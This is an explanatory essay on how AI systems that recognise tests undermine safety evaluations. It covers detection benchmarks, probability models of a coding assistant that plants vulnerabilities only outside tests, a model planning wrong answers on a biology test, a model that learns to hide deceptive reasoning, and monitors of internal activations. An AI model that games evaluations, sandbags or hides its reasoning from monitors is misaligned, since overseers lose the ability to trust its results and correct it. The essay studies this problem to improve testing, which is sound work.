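A theorem can also be true but fail to show that the robot is safe, because its assumptions don't hold. The stopping-distance theorem assumes that the robot slows by at least 2.5 metres per second every second. On ice it slows by only 0.87 and needs 2.9 metres to stop. Lean would still accept the proof, because the theorem doesn't cover ice. Assumptions can also contradict each other, for example if one file puts the braking delay below 0.3 seconds and another puts it above 0.5. Every requirement then follows from them, including "the robot never hits anyone", and the proof assistant reports no error.

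A reader can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A theorem about a pavement robot needs pages of definitions for sensors, surfaces and people, and somebody has to check each definition against the real street. Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but thought many of the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. The results of 2026 are consistent with his view.

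AI may also help with those earlier stages. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise draft specifications and to find cases where two versions disagree. An assistant that asked "what if the pavement is icy?" would have exposed the gap in the stopping theorem. Someone would still have to drive a robot on ice and measure its stopping distance to find out how well the tyres grip.

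## When the tested system can recognise a test

A tyre grips ice no better during a braking test than on an ordinary trip, but the diesel cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal behaved differently when tested. Their software detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode, so accurate laboratory readings did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

In an ordinary distribution shift, the mix of situations changes, but the solution behaves the same way in a given situation whether or not it is being tested. Developers can then expose a fault in driving on ice by adding icy trips to the tests. But a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test fails in exactly the situations that the tests leave out. Suppose every test has some feature that real use lacks. The total variation distance δ between tests and use is then 1, so the bound Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ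 allows a system that passes every test to fail every time in use. Running more tests with the same feature leaves δ at 1.

A system can recognise a test in this sense without being conscious or having a plan. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked for it during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those with a check.

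### What a clean sheet is worth

Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that has built an AI coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none of them reveals a security vulnerability in the code it writes. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case it sometimes plants a vulnerability.

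In the simplest case, a misaligned assistant misbehaves on 1% of inputs, independently and at the same rate in tests and in use. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the odds that an assistant is misaligned were even before testing, they fall to about 1 in 23,000 once it has passed every test.

Now suppose that the misaligned assistant writes secure code whenever it takes an input for a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, independently, its chance of passing them all is

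[1 − 0.01(1 − r)]^1000

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the assistant recognises every test, passing them all does not change the company's estimate of the probability that the assistant is misaligned. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, the company can compensate by running ten times as many, but only if those chances are independent. Suppose instead that it has a 90% chance of recognising the whole suite from a shared template and a 10% chance of recognising none of it. The probability of misalignment after it passes every test is then 47%, and adding more tests built on that template cannot lower it.

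The figure of 1 in 23,000 therefore depends on the assistant misbehaving as often in tests as in use, and on how many vulnerabilities the reviewers notice. If they notice only a fifth, the probability of misalignment after they report none is 12%, even if the assistant never recognises a test. The company's initial estimate matters much less, since a company that began 90% sure of misalignment would still end at about 1 in 2,600.

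Perfectly realistic tests do not restore the original figure if the assistant's rate of misbehaviour is itself a strategic choice. Kovařík and colleagues model an assistant that cannot tell tests from use and adopts whatever rate p gets the most vulnerabilities into real use on average. That means maximising

(1 − p)^1000 · p · 10,000

which peaks at p = 1/1,001. The company catches this assistant 63% of the time. If it doesn't, customers get about 10 vulnerabilities, compared with 100 at the fixed 1% rate, so realistic tests limit the damage as well as detecting the problem. The numbers are fragile, however. If writing secure code in real use were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as planting a vulnerability, its best rate would be zero. The paper presents these models as illustrations and warns against carrying their results straight over to real systems.

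It also finds that tests can become uninformative even when the system is far from able to always tell a test from real use, if real use sometimes contains features that no test reproduces. An example from Arvan's argument would be control of a real power grid.

### How well models tell tests from real use

The first systematic measurement was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts of evaluations and real use from 61 sources and asked nine models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. On transcripts of agents at work, model scores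 went as high as 0.95.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the experiment in *EvalDetectBench* with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that works well on one model can fail on another. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The human baseline of 0.92 came from different transcripts, so we can't tell from these scores whether people are still ahead.

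If a model's scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to recognising about 81% of tests while mistaking 19% of real conversations for tests. A misaligned coding assistant that had an independent 81% chance of recognising each of its 1,000 tests, and behaved well whenever it did, would have a 15% chance of passing them all. If an assistant passed every test, the probability that it was misaligned would then be about 13%.

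That calculation probably overstates what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Some of the apparent skill may also come from recognising a writing style. In one experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

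*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the finding came from the laboratory Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

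Developers first noticed the problem when remarks about being tested appeared in models' written reasoning. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% early in training to 80% by the end. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a new model's alignment because such remarks were too frequent for the results to be reliable.

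A model's internal activations can also distinguish tests from ordinary use when its answers don't mention the difference. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations of six open models that separates prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. In every model, at the best layer, this direction also separated ordinary conversations from an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The direction barely predicted which answers contained such signs, with a correlation below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted them at least as well.

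Benchmark prompts and casual conversations also differ in topic and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences. Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates the AUROC. But when the researchers shifted the activations of four models in the direction associated with evaluation, the models mentioned tests more often, so that direction has some influence on what they write.

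An internal signal or a remark that the model recognises a test does not show that it would have acted differently in real use. In one transcript that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to give wrong answers in a biology test, wrote that the scenario looked like a test of ethics, and then gave correct answers. The remark may have caused the change of plan, or the model may have been about to change it anyway. To find out, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

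Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, and their results support the sceptics. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect. The success rate rose if the stated purpose was correct and fell if it was wrong.

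All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed an evaluation's purpose wrongly. For instance, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would have respected in real use. Recognising a test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

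Li and colleagues also cite several experiments that point the other way, in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signal changed how models behaved in safety tests. Newer models may also react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an independent tester took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The tester spent a couple of days on the experiment, used a single task, and calls the results very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the drop may be another effect of knowing a test's purpose.

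In its latest system card, Anthropic tries to measure both whether a model suspects it is being tested and whether that suspicion influences its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals connect a suspicion of testing to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

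*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A model that checked its code twice because it suspected a test could score the same as one that abandoned a harmful plan for the same reason. The essay argues that the goal should be *invariance*, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Recognising a test would then not distort the results. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave this consistently, but a developer still has to measure whether training has achieved it.

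### Making tests resemble real use

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real conversations. In 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from a recorded conversation and having the new model write its own. The user's messages are then authentic, but the conversation still carries traces of the model that originally took part. Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages did not remove these traces. They recommend using conversations with earlier models from the same family.

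Recorded conversations contain dangerous situations only as often as users create them, so finding rare failures still requires very large samples. The recordings also can't show how a model would use access or abilities that earlier models lacked. For those cases, developers have to invent scenarios and make them convincing.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations in this way. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted to identify it. Internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test fell or stayed level on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The benefit may not last because, as Kovařík and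 colleagues point out, more capable AI will help developers write realistic tests but will also be better at spotting tests, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster.

Developers can also directly compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI is starting to track this gap. The comparison requires decisions in real use that match those in the tests, and many of them if failures are rare. A developer needs about 23,500 cases from tests and as many from real use to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate is 0.2% in use rather than the 0.1% seen in tests. The cases from real use also arrive only after release, so they can't inform the decision to release that model.

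### Reading the model's internal states

Testers can examine a model's internal activations before release, without relying on its output to reveal whether it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that uses two language models. One turns a snapshot of the tested model's activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which favours descriptions that capture the information in the activations.

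They applied it to 50 randomly chosen points in each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

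The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers give more weight to themes that recur at neighbouring points. The percentages are useful only for comparisons. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method found awareness less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because 50 points can easily miss a short remark in a long response. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

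A good monitor can show how many tests to discount, though it can't make a recognised test informative. Suppose the coding assistant recognises 900 of its 1,000 tests and a monitor flags 810 of those. The company discards the flagged tests and keeps 190, including the 100 that the assistant didn't recognise. It would then calculate a 15% chance (0.99^190) that a misaligned assistant passes, when the true chance is 37% (0.99^100). The 15% figure underestimates the risk, but it is far closer than the 0.004% the company would calculate without the monitor.

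Monitors that read a model's internal activity are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

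Monitors that look for internal signs that a model recognises a test could become less reliable if developers train models against them. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive written reasoning, and the model learned to hide the signs while keeping the behaviour. Penalising internal signs of recognition might have the same effect, so developers who want to use a monitor's readings as evidence have good reason to keep them out of training.
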